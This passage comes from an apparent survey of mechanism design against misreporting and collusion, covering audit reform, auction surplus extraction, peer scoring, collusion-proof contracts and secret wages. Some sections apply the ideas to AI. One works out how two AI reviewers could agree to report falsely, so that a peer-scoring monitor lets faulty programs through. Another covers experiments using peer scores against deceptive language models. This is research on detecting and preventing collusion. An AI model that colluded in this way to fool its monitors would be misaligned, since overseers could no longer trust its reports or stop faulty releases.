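About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

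The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The worst polluters therefore had the most to lose from a truthful report. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost 1,300 dollars per plant and produced 7,300 dollars in benefits, mainly from cleaner water and air.

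The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group received all of them. Reported pollution at these plants jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the other parts depend on each other. Higher pay without re-checks would leave auditors free to take the money and keep lying, and re-checks would do little if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would bring in business. They also warn that the effects might fade after the two years they studied, for example if auditors began to collude with the engineers who re-checked their work.

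## Scoring agents' reports against each other

The re-checks in Gujarat worked because engineers could measure the same chimneys again. Often a principal has only the agents' own reports. It can still deter lies if the agents' private information is correlated, because what each agent knows then affects what it expects the others to report. This can work even when the correlation is much weaker than in Baliga's council, where the builder knew exactly what the supervisor had learned.

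### An auction that leaves bidders no rent

Suppose a gallery offers a painting to two collectors. Each values it at either 100 or 250 euros, with equal probability, and knows only her own value. Their tastes are similar, so each thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the other's value is the same as hers. The gallery holds a second-price auction, in which the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. A collector does best to bid her true value, since her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays. If her value is 100, she gains nothing. If it is 250, she has a 20 per cent chance of facing a collector whose value is 100 and gaining 150 euros, so her information rent is 30 euros on average.

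Crémer and McLean (1988) showed in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* that a seller can often take all of this rent by adding lotteries to the auction. Each bidder's lottery depends only on what the others bid, as Fu, Haghpanah and colleagues (2014) explain in *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling*. Here, each collector receives 10 euros if the other bids 100 and pays 40 if the other bids 250. A collector with a value of 100 breaks even on average, because she expects to receive 10 four times in five and pay 40 one time in five. A collector with a value of 250 faces the opposite odds and loses 30 on average, which equals her rent. Neither collector's bid affects her own lottery, so both still bid truthfully. The gallery earns 190 on average, as much as if it knew both values and charged the keener collector her full value.

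The bet works because the two types of collector disagree about the odds. With more than two possible values, this auction requires the beliefs associated with the different values to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

The result puzzled economists because it suggests that private information is often worth nothing to the people who have it. One explanation is that the bets are hard to enforce. A collector can lose the auction and still owe 40 euros, so she breaks even only on average. The bets also grow as the correlation weakens. If the chance that the two values match is 51 per cent instead of 80, the gallery must pay out about 1,801 euros or collect about 1,874 to recover a rent of 73.50 euros. In *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, Amarante (2003) credits Robert with showing that full extraction fails if bidders have limited liability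 or dislike risk.

Collusion can also make it fail. Two collectors who both value the painting at 250 could agree to bid 100. Each would then receive 10 instead of paying 40, and the winner would get the painting for 100.

### Using another agent's report as the outcome

The gallery's bets take money from the collectors but don't affect what they report. A principal can also use bets to make honesty pay, by means of a proper scoring rule. Such a rule pays for a forecast in a way that gives the forecaster the highest average payment for stating what she really believes. Under the quadratic rule, someone who gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on receives 2*pₖ* − Σ*pⱼ*² if outcome *k* occurs. If her true beliefs are *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, her expected score is

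Σ*qⱼ*² − Σ(*qⱼ* − *pⱼ*)².

She can't change the first sum. The second is smallest when her forecast matches her beliefs, so a lie worsens her expected score by the squared distance between the two.

A principal normally pays a forecaster after seeing the outcome. If the principal will never learn the outcome, it can score the forecast against another agent's report instead. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents whose aims and abilities are unknown, and also models one AI monitoring another.

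In their example, the state of the world is 1 or 0 with equal probability. In state 1, both agents are type H. In state 0, one agent, picked at random, is type L and the other is type H. The principal wants both agents to take action 1 in state 1 and action 0 in state 0, but the agents always prefer action 1. For example, the agents could be two AI systems reviewing a program that is either sound or faulty. If it is faulty, exactly one of them notices the fault and becomes type L. Both want to release the program even if it is faulty.

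An agent of type L knows that the other is of type H, so its beliefs about the other being H or L are (1, 0). An agent of type H has beliefs (2/3, 1/3). The principal asks each agent for its type, treats the answer as a forecast of the other's report, and applies the quadratic rule. For example, if both report H, each scores 2 × 2/3 − (4/9 + 1/9) = 7/9. The full set of scores is:

| | Other reports H | Other reports L |
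|---|---|---|
| Agent reports H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Agent reports L | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, telling the truth is the best reply for both types, by a margin of 2/9. An agent of type H averages 5/9 if it reports H and 1/3 if it reports L, while an agent of type L averages 1 if it reports L and 7/9 if it reports H.

The principal tells both agents to take action 1 only if both report H. It adds a payment that cancels their preference for action 1, and an unlimited penalty for disobeying. The agents then always choose the right action, and the principal gets its maximum payoff of 1. Bergemann and colleagues prove more generally that if no two types of an agent hold the same beliefs about the other agents, large enough scores can get the agents to follow any rule they can carry out.

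### A pact to report H

This proof covers lies by one agent at a time. Bergemann and colleagues don't calculate what the two agents could gain by agreeing on their reports, but the scores in their example are enough to calculate it.

An honest agent has a 3/4 chance of being type H, where it averages 5/9, and a 1/4 chance of being type L, where it scores 1, so its overall average is 6/9. If both agents always report H, each scores 7/9 every time. They then always take action 1, which is right only half the time, so the principal's payoff falls from 1 to 1/2. In the software example, every faulty program is released. Larger scores would not prevent this, because doubling them would also double what the agents gain from the pact.

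But each agent would also gain by breaking the pact. If the other always reports H, an agent scores 1 by reporting L and only 7/9 by reporting H, whatever its type. The pact therefore needs enforcement, which repetition could provide. If any breach makes both agents report honestly from then on, the pact holds as long as each gives the next round at least two-thirds as much weight as the current one.

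Whether an agent wants to join the pact also depends on whether it knows its type. Both agents want to join before they learn their types. An agent that already knows it is of type L can score 1 by reporting honestly, so it would refuse unless the other agent compensated it.

### Which coalitions a payment scheme can resist

Jurca and Faltings (2009) studied how timing and side payments affect collusion among customers who review a product or service in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*. In their example, a plumber is good with probability 0.8. A good plumber satisfies 90 per cent of customers and a bad one 15 per cent. A website compares each review with one other and pays only if they match, $1.54 for two good reviews and $2.62 for two bad ones. A satisfied customer thinks the other customer is 87 per cent likely to be satisfied too, so she expects $1.34 from a good review and $0.34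 from a bad one. A dissatisfied customer expects $1.60 from a bad review and $0.60 from a good one.

Honest customers earn about $1.41 on average. If they all agree to write bad reviews, they earn $2.62 each. Unlike with the pact to report H, nobody gains by breaking this agreement, because a review that doesn't match earns nothing. The difference comes from the kind of correlation. An agent of type L expects the other to be of type H, so the scores reward it for disagreeing. Customers of the same plumber tend to have similar experiences, so the website must reward agreement, which colluders can easily produce. Jurca and Faltings point out the same weakness in the ESP Game, in which two strangers earned points for giving an image the same label, so a group of players could agree to label every picture "the".

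Their solution is to compare each review with at least three others and pay for it when exactly one of the others disagrees. Even good plumbers sometimes do a bad job, so honest reviews are rarely unanimous. With four customers, the website pays about $12.40 for a bad review if exactly one of the other three is good, and about $6.30 for a good review if exactly two of the others are good. If all four write good reviews, they earn nothing, and each would rather write a bad one because the website also pays a token amount to anyone who contradicts an otherwise unanimous group.

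Jurca and Faltings worked out what payment schemes can achieve against different coalitions, assuming that anyone outside the coalition is honest:

| Who colludes | When they coordinate | Side payments | Best result for the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Before seeing their signals, all using the same strategy | No | Honesty is the only equilibrium |
| Everyone | Before, using different strategies | No | Other equilibria exist, but none is better for everyone than honesty |
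| Everyone | After | No | No scheme makes honesty strictly best |
| Everyone | Before or after | Yes | No scheme prevents collusion |
| Some agents | Before | No | Honesty is the only equilibrium for the colluders |
| One person with many fake identities | After | Yes | The person reports the correct number of good and bad signals |

Coordinating after they see their signals helps colluders because each can find out what the others will report. An agent's payment depends only on the reports, so once it knows the others' reports, the same answer pays best whatever its own signal was. In the H and L example, an agent that knows the other will report H does best to report L, even if its own type is H.

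If everyone colludes and can make side payments, the group chooses the reports that bring in the most money and splits it. Jurca and Faltings prove that, with one honest outsider, a website can get honest information from a person who controls all the other reports, because that person must still predict the outsider's report. However, the payments can be very large.

When colluders can't pay each other, the website's operator may want honesty to be each colluder's best choice whatever the others do. No payment scheme can achieve this if more than half of the agents collude. In simulations, this protection cost almost nothing extra as long as fewer than a third of the agents colluded, but the cost rose exponentially beyond that.

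These results assume that signals are either good or bad, that everyone starts with the same beliefs and that agents don't randomise. The website must also know roughly how many agents might collude.

### What the principal must know and be able to pay

Peer scoring needs larger rewards when different types have similar beliefs. Suppose one type puts the chance that the other agent will report H at 51 per cent, and another type puts it at 50 per cent. The squared distance between these beliefs is only 0.0002, so the principal must multiply the scores by 5,000 to offset a gain of 1 from lying. Limited liability usually rules out such large stakes for people. Bergemann and colleagues assume that rewards for AI agents are free and unlimited, since raising a number used in training need not cost money. Raising the number helps only if the agent cares about it, and they acknowledge that the preferences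 that emerge from training are often opaque.

The principal must also know what each type believes. In the H and L example, the principal sets the scores assuming that a type H agent believes the other agent is type H with probability 2/3. If the type H agent actually puts that probability above 5/6, it does better by falsely reporting L.

Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, study a principal who knows only a range of possible beliefs for each type of agent. They find that the principal can still take all the agents' rent if the ranges are narrow enough, but not if they are wide. If the ranges overlap enough, the principal can only offer every type the same contract.

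Data can replace some of this knowledge. Suppose the gallery knows that the collectors' values are correlated in one of a finite list of ways, each of which would allow full extraction, but doesn't know which. Fu and colleagues show that it can still take the whole rent if it makes the bets depend on a sample of past values as well as on the bids. One past pair of values is enough if no pattern on the list is a weighted sum of the others, though the gallery might need far more data to identify the true pattern.

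However much data the seller has, bets on the rival's bid cannot separate two types who value the painting differently but hold the same beliefs about their rival, because any such bet would cost both types the same on average. *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (Heifetz and Neeman, 2006) shows that whether full extraction is typical depends on which sets of beliefs economists treat as possible, and on whether people's beliefs about others reveal their own preferences.

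### Peer scores for language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a separate language model, called the expert, to estimate the probabilities that Bergemann and colleagues assume the principal knows. Several models answer the same question. The expert estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after seeing a second model's answer. The second model's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. The expert does not have to decide whether either answer is correct.

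Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all the models and experts share the same prior beliefs, and that no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected payoff. With a large and varied enough group, honesty remains approximately an equilibrium even if their priors differ. As they acknowledge, these proofs don't cover collusion. A pact can give its members a higher payoff than honesty without being an equilibrium, and the pact to report H is an example.

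In one experiment, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Using a judge with 7 billion parameters to rate the answers directly worked less well.

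Weak experts often did better than strong ones at telling honest models from deceptive ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so it relies more on the answer it sees and predicts worse when that answer is misleading. Models that judged answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer scores still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times larger.

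The results varied widely, though. The honest copy of a model outscored its deceptive copy on 44 to 81 per cent of questions, depending on the models involved. Across sets of questions, the correlation between average peer scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The models mostly date from 2023 and 2024 and are much weaker than current ones.

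Qiu and colleagues also varied how many models in a group of four were deceptive. All four were copies of the same model with different instructions. With an expert of 7 billion parameters, a single deceptive model scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive models scored higher. With an expert of 360 million parameters, honest models still scored higher when two were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. Even then, a deceptive model would on the whole have raised its score by switching to honesty while the others kept lying.

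Peer scores might merely reward answers that resemble the majority's. To test this, Qiu and colleagues used three honest and three deceptive models from different families, and again found that weaker experts resisted deception better. But the deceptive models had not agreed on what to say and were not trying to raise each other's scores. A harder test would use models that coordinate on false answers chosen to be easy to predict from one another.

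## Colluders who do not know each other's private information

An agent that already knew it was of type L would join the pact to report H only if the other agent compensated it. But the other agent can't see its type, so an agent of type H could demand the same compensation. Colluders who don't know each other's types therefore face the same problem as the principal. To learn what each member gives up by joining, the group must leave that member an information rent, and these rents may add up to more than the group can gain.

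Colluding is harder when the colluders don't know each other's private information, as it was for the supervisor who didn't know what a chair cost the workshop. Most earlier research on collusion among agents of equal rank assumed that they could learn each other's secrets for free. Laffont (1997) objects in the French survey *Collusion et information asymétrique* that this work never explained why the principal couldn't learn them the same way.

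### An organiser with no information

Someone has to propose the side contract. If one of the agents does so, the proposal may reveal something about that agent's type. Laffont and Martimort (1997), in *Collusion under Asymmetric Information*, avoid this complication by imagining a third party who organises the collusion. The organiser knows neither agent's type, wants the largest total gain for the two of them and can enforce what they agree. It has no money of its own, so whatever one agent receives in side payments the other must pay. Events happen in this order:

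1. Each agent learns its own type.
2. The principal offers a contract. If either agent refuses, there is no deal.
3. The organiser proposes a side contract. If either agent refuses it, both play the principal's contract independently.
4. If both accept, they report their types to the organiser, which tells them what to report to the principal.
5. The principal carries out the contract, and the agents make their side payments.

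No such organiser need exist. Laffont and Martimort use it as a shortcut for the repeated dealings through which collusion develops.

A side contract must give each agent a reason to tell its organiser the truth. It must also offer every type of agent at least as much as that type expects from refusing and playing the principal's contract honestly. That expectation depends on what the other agent infers from the refusal. Laffont and Martimort call a contract weakly collusion-proof if the organiser can't improve on proposing nothing, assuming that a refusal doesn't change anyone's beliefs.

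*Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) proves that the principal can restrict its search to weakly collusion-proof contracts. This extends Tirole's equivalence principle to colluders who have private information. Suppose the principal offers a contract *G*, and the organiser's best response is a side contract *S*. As in Tirole's argument, the principal could instead offer a single contract that directly gives the agents what *G* and *S* together would give them.

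If the organiser could improve on this combined contract with another side contract, *S*′, it could have responded to *G* with *S* and *S*′ together, so *S* would not have been its best response. Refusing to collude is also at least as attractive as before, because an agent who refuses now gets what it would have got under *S*, and *S* had to be worth accepting.

Besides their types, the agents know what side contract they have signed. The principal could ask them about it, but the organiser could then tell them how to answer, the principal could ask about those instructions too, and so on without end. Laffont and Martimort avoid this by letting the principal ask only about types, which they acknowledge is an arbitrary choice in the colluders' favour.

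### Two builders and one repair

If the agents' types are independent, collusion need not cost the principal anything. Laffont and Martimort proved this in 1997 for two agents who each have two possible costs and whose outputs are useless without each other. The result requires that the principal be free to treat the agents differently even when they are identical. If the contract has to be anonymous, with pay that depends on what an agent reports but not on who the agent is, collusion does cost the principal something. Laffont suggests that agents might impose such a restriction themselves, by agreeing to split equally everything the principal pays them.

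In *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, Che and Kim (2006) found a much more general method, which they introduce with an example like this one. A council needs a repair that it values at 3 (all amounts are in thousands of euros). Two builders, Anna and Ben, could do it. Each builder's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only that builder knows it. In a second-price auction, the lower bidder does the repair and receives the higher bid. Both bid their true costs, so the council pays the higher cost, which averages 2/3. No other contract is cheaper for the council if the builders don't collude.

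Anna and Ben can collude in an ordinary auction even though neither knows the other's cost. Before the auction, each offers an amount for the right to bid without competition. A builder with cost *θ* offers (1 − *θ*)/3. Whoever offers more pays that amount to the other, who then bids 1 in the council's auction. The builder with the lower cost still does the repair, but the council always pays 1.

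Suppose instead that the council pays a fixed 2/3 to the builder with the higher bid. That builder must then pay the lower bidder the amount of the lower bid to do the repair. In equilibrium, a builder with cost *θ* bids 1/2 + *θ*/3. To check this, suppose Ben follows this rule and Anna, whose cost is *θ*, bids as if it were *x*. She does the repair if Ben's cost is above *x*. Otherwise, she receives 2/3 and pays his bid. Her average gain is

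(1 − *x*)(1/2 + *x*/3 − *θ*) + *x*/6 − *x*²/6.

The slope of this expression is *θ* − *x*, so her gain is highest when *x* = *θ*. It then equals (1 − *θ*)²/2, which is what she would get on average in an honest second-price auction.

If Anna's cost is 0.3 and Ben's is 0.6, the three possibilities are:

| | Council pays | Anna gains | Ben gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction, no collusion | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
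| Second-price auction, collusion | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Fixed payment | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

With the fixed payment, the builders together earn 2/3 minus the cost of the repair. No agreement about bids can increase the 2/3, and the cheaper builder already does the work, so they have nothing to gain by colluding. The council could get the same result by paying 2/3 to a consortium of builders and letting it decide who does the repair.

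### When the colluders would prefer a different outcome

The outcome the council wants is also the best one for the builders, but a principal often wants an outcome that wastes something. Suppose a gallery offers a painting to two collectors whose values are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 3,600 euros. The gallery earns the most, 1,500 euros on average, if it refuses to sell for less than 1,800, because this makes collectors who value the painting highly pay more. The painting then sometimes goes unsold, whereas the collectors would prefer that one of them always got it.

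*Auction design in the presence of collusion* (Pavlov, 2008) compares several auctions for this case. In a second-price auction with a minimum bid of 1,800, colluding collectors pay only the minimum, and the gallery's average income falls to 1,350. Che and Kim's method instead charges each collector a fee of 750. A collector who wants to bid must then pay the bid to the other collector, and the higher bidder gets the painting. If neither bids, the gallery keeps it. In equilibrium, only collectors with values of at least 1,800 bid, and the gallery always receives 1,500.

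Suppose an organiser tries to arrange for the keener collector to get the painting more often. It doesn't know their values, so it must leave them rents to learn who is keener, as the gallery would have to. The table compares the money available for these rents with the amount required, depending on the lowest value at which a collector can get the painting:

| Lowest value | Average value of the painting to whoever gets it | Left after the gallery's 1,500 | Rents required |
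|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,400 | 900 | 1,200 |
| 900 | 2,362.50 | 862.50 | 1,012.50 |
| 1,800 | 2,100 | 600 | 600 |
| 2,700 | 1,387.50 | −112.50 | 187.50 |

The averages count the painting as worth nothing to the collectors when neither gets it. Always giving it to the keener collector would add 300 to the painting's average value but raise the rents by 600. The organiser can afford only the outcome that the gallery wants, because what is left after paying the rents is exactly what the gallery could have earned from the same outcome. If another outcome left more than 1,500, the gallery would have chosen it.

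Che and Kim prove that this method works for any number of agents with independent types, and for almost any kind of product or cost. If an outcome *q* is worth *V*(*q*) to the principal, and the principal could earn *Π* on average without collusion, the contract makes its payments to the agents add up to

*V*(*q*) − *Π*.

The principal then keeps *Π* whatever the agents report. Each possible report can still earn an agent the same average payment as in the best contract without collusion, so each agent has the same reasons to take part and tell the truth.

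The principal doesn't need to know whose interests the organiser favours, or even whether there is an organiser. Che and Kim show that the principal can also get its full payoff if one of two agents proposes the side contract. This result needs somewhat stronger assumptions, including that refusing the proposal doesn't change anyone's beliefs.

### Two agents with correlated types

Crémer and McLean showed that a principal can often take all the rent of agents whose types are correlated, if the agents don't collude. Laffont calls it a paradox that the principal can exploit agents best when they know each other best. Such agents are also well placed to collude, and Laffont and Martimort's 2000 paper examines what happens when they do.

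In their model, a government provides a public good to two agents, each of whom places either a high or a low value on it. Suppose a city plans a park for two districts. Each district values a square metre at either 300 or 200 euros, with equal probability, and knows only its own value. A park of *x* square metres costs *x*²/2 euros. The city taxes the districts according to their reports and covers the rest of the cost from other taxes, which harm the economy by 25 cents for every euro raised. If the city knew both values, it would build 600 square metres when both are high, 500 when one is high and 400 when both are low.

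Suppose there is a 55 per cent chance that the two values match. If the districts don't collude, the city can build the ideal park and leave them no rent on average, but only with extreme taxes. Neither district gains by lying alone, but they do gain by lying together. If both truthfully report high values, each ends up 245,250 euros worse off than with no park. If both falsely report low values, each gains 244,750 euros.

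To prevent such agreements, the city must make the taxes less extreme, and it can then no longer take all the rent. It therefore makes the park smaller when a district reports a low value, so that a district with a high value has less to gain by lying. Laffont and Martimort's formulas give these sizes, in square metres:

| Chance that the values match | One high value, no collusion | One high value, collusion | No high value, no collusion | No high value, collusion |
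|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 480 | 480 | 360 | 360 |
| 51% | 500 | 479 | 400 | 361 |
| 55% | 500 | 477 | 400 | 365 |
| 60% | 500 | 473 | 400 | 369 |

The park is always 600 square metres when both values are high. At 50 per cent the values are independent, so collusion makes no difference. If the districts can collude, the size of the best park changes gradually with the correlation, rather than jumping to its ideal size as soon as there is any correlation. Their combined rent with collusion averages about 42,000 euros in every row, whereas without collusion any correlation reduces it to zero.

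Collusion thus removes the strangest feature of Crémer and McLean's result, that slight correlation is as useful to the principal as strong correlation. Limited liability and risk aversion would remove it too, but Laffont finds collusion a more attractive explanation because it doesn't require an extra assumption about what agents can pay.

The districts' ignorance of each other's values hardly helps the city when those values are only weakly correlated. The constraints on the taxes have the same form as if the districts could prove their values to each other. Ignorance helps the city much more when the values almost always match. The city can then refuse to build anything if the reports differ, which does little harm because they rarely do. If both districts report low values, the city builds nearly the ideal 400 square metres, and the districts keep almost no rent.

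Two districts with different values would like to agree to both report low values, so that they at least get a park. But if an organiser allowed this, a district with a high value would be tempted to tell the organiser that its value was low. The other district's value is almost certainly high too, so the organiser would think the values differed and have both report low values, which would reduce their taxes. To keep districts with high values honest, the organiser would have to pay them nearly every time, but it could gain from the agreement only in the rare cases where the values differ.

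If the districts can prove their values to each other, this obstacle disappears. The city then builds about 360 square metres unless both values are high. When both are high, the districts keep a combined rent of about 72,000 euros.

### What a third agent adds

Making the agents bear the whole result fails for two agents with correlated types because the contract must meet too many conditions. If types are independent, Anna can infer nothing from her own type about what Ben will report, so only her average payment for each report matters. If types are correlated, that average also depends on her true type, so the contract must set the right average for each combination of true and reported type.

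For two agents with two types each, the contract specifies eight payments, one to each agent for each of the four pairs of reports. The averages impose eight conditions, and keeping the principal's result constant adds one for each pair of reports. Twelve conditions on eight payments generally have no solution.

If the principal adds a third agent with three possible types, there are twelve combinations of reports and 36 payments, but only 29 conditions. Some of those conditions might still conflict, but Che and Kim show that a solution exists if two of the agents' reports affect the overall pattern of reports in sufficiently different ways. A lie by Anna must not look, on average, like anything Ben could report. This requirement almost always fails with only two agents, but the third agent's reports provide independent evidence about both.

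The condition holds for almost every pattern of correlation if there are at least four agents, or if there are three and at least one of them has more than two types. The principal can then take all the rent and get the efficient outcome even if everyone colludes. Larger groups are therefore easier to control here, unlike in the team of ten, where the outsider had to bribe only one person.

But the proof for correlated types assumes that the agents collude either all together or not at all. Dequiedt and Martimort (2006), in *Mechanism Design with Private Communication*, note that this assumption rules out smaller coalitions. For example, two of three agents might collude at the expense of both the third agent and the principal. Che and Kim leave open whether the principal can prevent this, and at what cost, when types are correlated.

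When types are independent, the principal can address collusion if it can identify two agents who will belong to any coalition that forms. It makes those two bear all the variation in the principal's result. Every other agent gets a contract that makes participating and reporting honestly worthwhile whatever the others report, so the coalition can't drive them away. The principal doesn't need to know who else is colluding.

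### What the proofs require

The fixed payment for the repair protects the council only if the builders don't mind risk, can afford losses and accept the contract before they can collude. Other contracts of this kind also work only if the colluders don't learn each other's types or can't resell what they receive.

**Indifference to risk.** The council's cost is certain only because the builders bear all the risk. A builder whose cost is 1 always makes the higher bid. She receives 2/3 and pays Ben's bid, which can be anywhere from 1/2 to 5/6, so she may gain or lose up to 1/6. She breaks even on average, but if she dislikes risk, she will refuse the contract unless the council pays her more. She would face no risk in a second-price auction.

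**The builders must have enough money.** The lower bid exceeds 2/3 whenever both builders' costs are above 1/2, which happens one time in four. The higher bidder must then add her own money to what the council paid her. If she has none, the other builder doesn't get paid in full.

But limited liability doesn't always make collusion costly. In *Failure to Collude in the Presence of Asymmetric Information*, Jeon (2005) studies two divisions of a firm that make matching parts, have correlated costs and can quit rather than take a loss. Limited liability leaves them some rent even if they don't collude, but Jeon finds that collusion costs the firm nothing more if the divisions don't know each other's costs. When the correlation is strong and positive, this result holds only if the probability that both divisions have low costs is higher than the probability that a particular division has low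 costs and the other has high costs.

With a strong positive correlation, the firm orders very little when one division has low costs and the other high costs. They would like to claim that both have high costs, since this would increase the order and the low-cost division's rent. But a larger order for divisions that claim high costs also gives a low-cost division more reason to lie to the organiser, and keeping it honest costs more than the group would gain.

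**Acceptance before collusion.** If both builders have costs of 0.9, a payment of 2/3 doesn't cover the repair. Each is still willing to sign without knowing the other's cost, because it may well be lower. But if they can collude before signing, they may refuse the contract. For instance, they could refuse whenever both costs exceed 0.8 and use side payments to make each builder slightly better off, whatever their cost. The council would then go without its repair one time in 25 and lose a gain of 2.33 each time.

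In Pavlov's solution, the gallery charges the collectors only when it sells the painting. If just one collector bids, they pay the gallery 2,000 euros. If both bid, the higher bidder gets the painting and pays their bid to the other collector, who pays the gallery 2,000 euros. A collector with a value *v* of at least 1,800 bids *v*/3 + 1,300, and one with a lower value doesn't bid. The gallery sells the painting three times out of four, so it still earns 1,500 euros on average.

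The collectors could agree to buy only if one of them values the painting at more than 2,000 euros. This would increase their total gain by about 6 euros on average. But if they shared the gains equally, a collector with a value of 3,600 euros would expect about 1,297 euros from the plan, compared with 1,350 from bidding honestly, so she would refuse to join. Pavlov proves that every other plan that changes the outcome also makes some type of collector worse off.

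This solution relies on the gallery sometimes keeping the painting. Che and Kim (2009), in *Optimal collusion-proof auctions*, show that a seller can earn as much as it would without collusion, even from bidders who collude on whether to take part, if the seller would sometimes choose not to sell, at least one bidder doesn't collude, or the bidders form more than one cartel. The council's repair meets none of these conditions, because the council always wants the work done and both builders belong to the same cartel.

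**No resale between two correlated agents.** Che and Kim's proofs allow colluders to trade what they receive, so resale does no harm if types are independent or there are enough agents. Resale matters when there are two buyers with correlated types. For example, a coffee roaster that sells to two cafés might offer little coffee to a café that reports low demand, so that a busy café won't pretend to be quiet. If the cafés can pool and redivide their deliveries, they can partly undo this restriction.

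*Collusion-Proof Mechanism Design in Two-Agent Nonlinear Pricing Environments* (Meng and Tian, 2014) finds that resale can cost the seller more than coordinated reports alone. Resale also brings back a jump at zero correlation in the best result the seller can get under collusion. As a positive correlation shrinks towards zero, that result stays below what the seller could get if demands were independent. With a negative correlation, this gap disappears. The cafés' ignorance of each other's demand hinders collusion when their demands are weakly negatively correlated, but not when they are weakly positively correlated.

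**Known beliefs.** The builders' bids depend on what each believes about the other. Bidding 1/2 + *θ*/3 is best only if Anna thinks Ben's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and expects him to think the same about hers. In a second-price auction without collusion, she could bid her true cost whatever she believed about Ben. If the council is wrong about the builders' beliefs, it still pays 2/3 once both have signed, but the more expensive builder may do the repair, or either may refuse to sign. Che and Kim expect that a contract that works for a wider range of beliefs would leave the principal materially worse off.

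Pavlov's design assumes that the two collectors don't know each other's values. If they do, the organiser doesn't need to pay them rents to find out who values the painting more. They would buy it whenever one of them valued it at more than 2,000 and share the gain, and the gallery's average income would fall from 1,500 to about 1,383.

The council's contract depends less on Anna and Ben not knowing each other's costs. If they learn them after signing, the council still pays 2/3 and the cheaper builder still does the work. If they know them before signing, they can refuse the contract whenever both costs are above 2/3, which happens one time in nine. So how ignorant the agents must be of each other's information, and for how long, depends on the contract.

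The assumption that colluders don't know each other's private information is hardest to defend when they have worked together for years or can show each other their accounts. In *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information*, Kudva, Dowling and Aswani (2025) assume instead that colluding bidders share everything and act as one. Their auction uses software to predict which bidders are colluding, then sets a single price based on the bids of those predicted to be honest. These bidders can buy first at that price, and the suspected colluders can buy whatever is left. If the predictions are correct, no bidder gains by bidding dishonestly, whether colluding or not. The paper's bounds suggest that mistaking an honest bidder for a colluder does more damage than missing a colluder.

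## Secret and random incentives that make colluders distrust each other

Two builders who have shared an office for years probably know each other's costs, so a principal can't count on their ignorance. But the principal can give one of them a new secret by setting part of their pay at random and telling only that builder the result.

### A secret wage

*Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2018) applies this idea to a monitor's wage. Suppose a factory can save 50 by dumping waste (all amounts are in thousands of euros). An inspector always sees whether it dumps, and if she reports dumping, prosecution costs the factory 100. The factory can make one offer to bribe her to destroy the evidence. If she accepts, the environmental agency always finds out later, but by then it can only dismiss her, so she loses her wage.

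If an inspector's wage is fixed and the factory knows it, the factory can bribe her with slightly more than that wage. A factory that dumps waste and bribes her gains 50 minus her wage, so the agency must pay her at least 50 to prevent this.

Now suppose only the inspector knows her wage, and let *F*(*b*) be the chance that it is no more than *b*. A factory that dumps waste and offers *b* pays the bribe with probability *F*(*b*) and the penalty of 100 otherwise. Its average gain is

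50 − *bF*(*b*) − 100(1 − *F*(*b*)) = (100 − *b*)*F*(*b*) − 50.

The agency deters dumping if this is never positive, which means that *F*(*b*) can be at most 50/(100 − *b*). To keep wages low, the agency makes *F*(*b*) equal to this limit for every *b* from 0 to 50. Half of all inspectors then earn nothing beyond what they could earn elsewhere, and the others earn various amounts up to 50. A token bribe succeeds half the time, a bribe of 25 two times in three and a bribe of 50 always, but none of them leaves the factory a profit. To find the average wage, add up the chance that the wage exceeds *b* over all values of *b*:

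∫₀⁵⁰ (1 − 50/(100 − *b*)) d*b* = 50 − 50 ln 2 ≈ 15.3.

Secrecy therefore cuts the wage bill by 69 per cent. Even a simple scheme in which half the inspectors earn 50 and half earn nothing would deter dumping, at an average wage of 25. A higher penalty makes secrecy more valuable, because the factory loses more when an inspector refuses its bribe. If the penalty is 200, the average secret wage falls to 6.8, while the fixed wage stays at 50. If the agency detects destroyed evidence only half the time, all these wages double.

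The example assumes that inspectors never find evidence against an innocent factory. Stapenhurst and Clausen (2026) point out in *Turning Bribes into Lemons* that the scheme fails without this assumption. A factory facing evidence, guilty or not, then always does better by offering at least a small bribe, and some inspectors will take it. The factory may also have less reason to obey the law.

### When inspectors already differ

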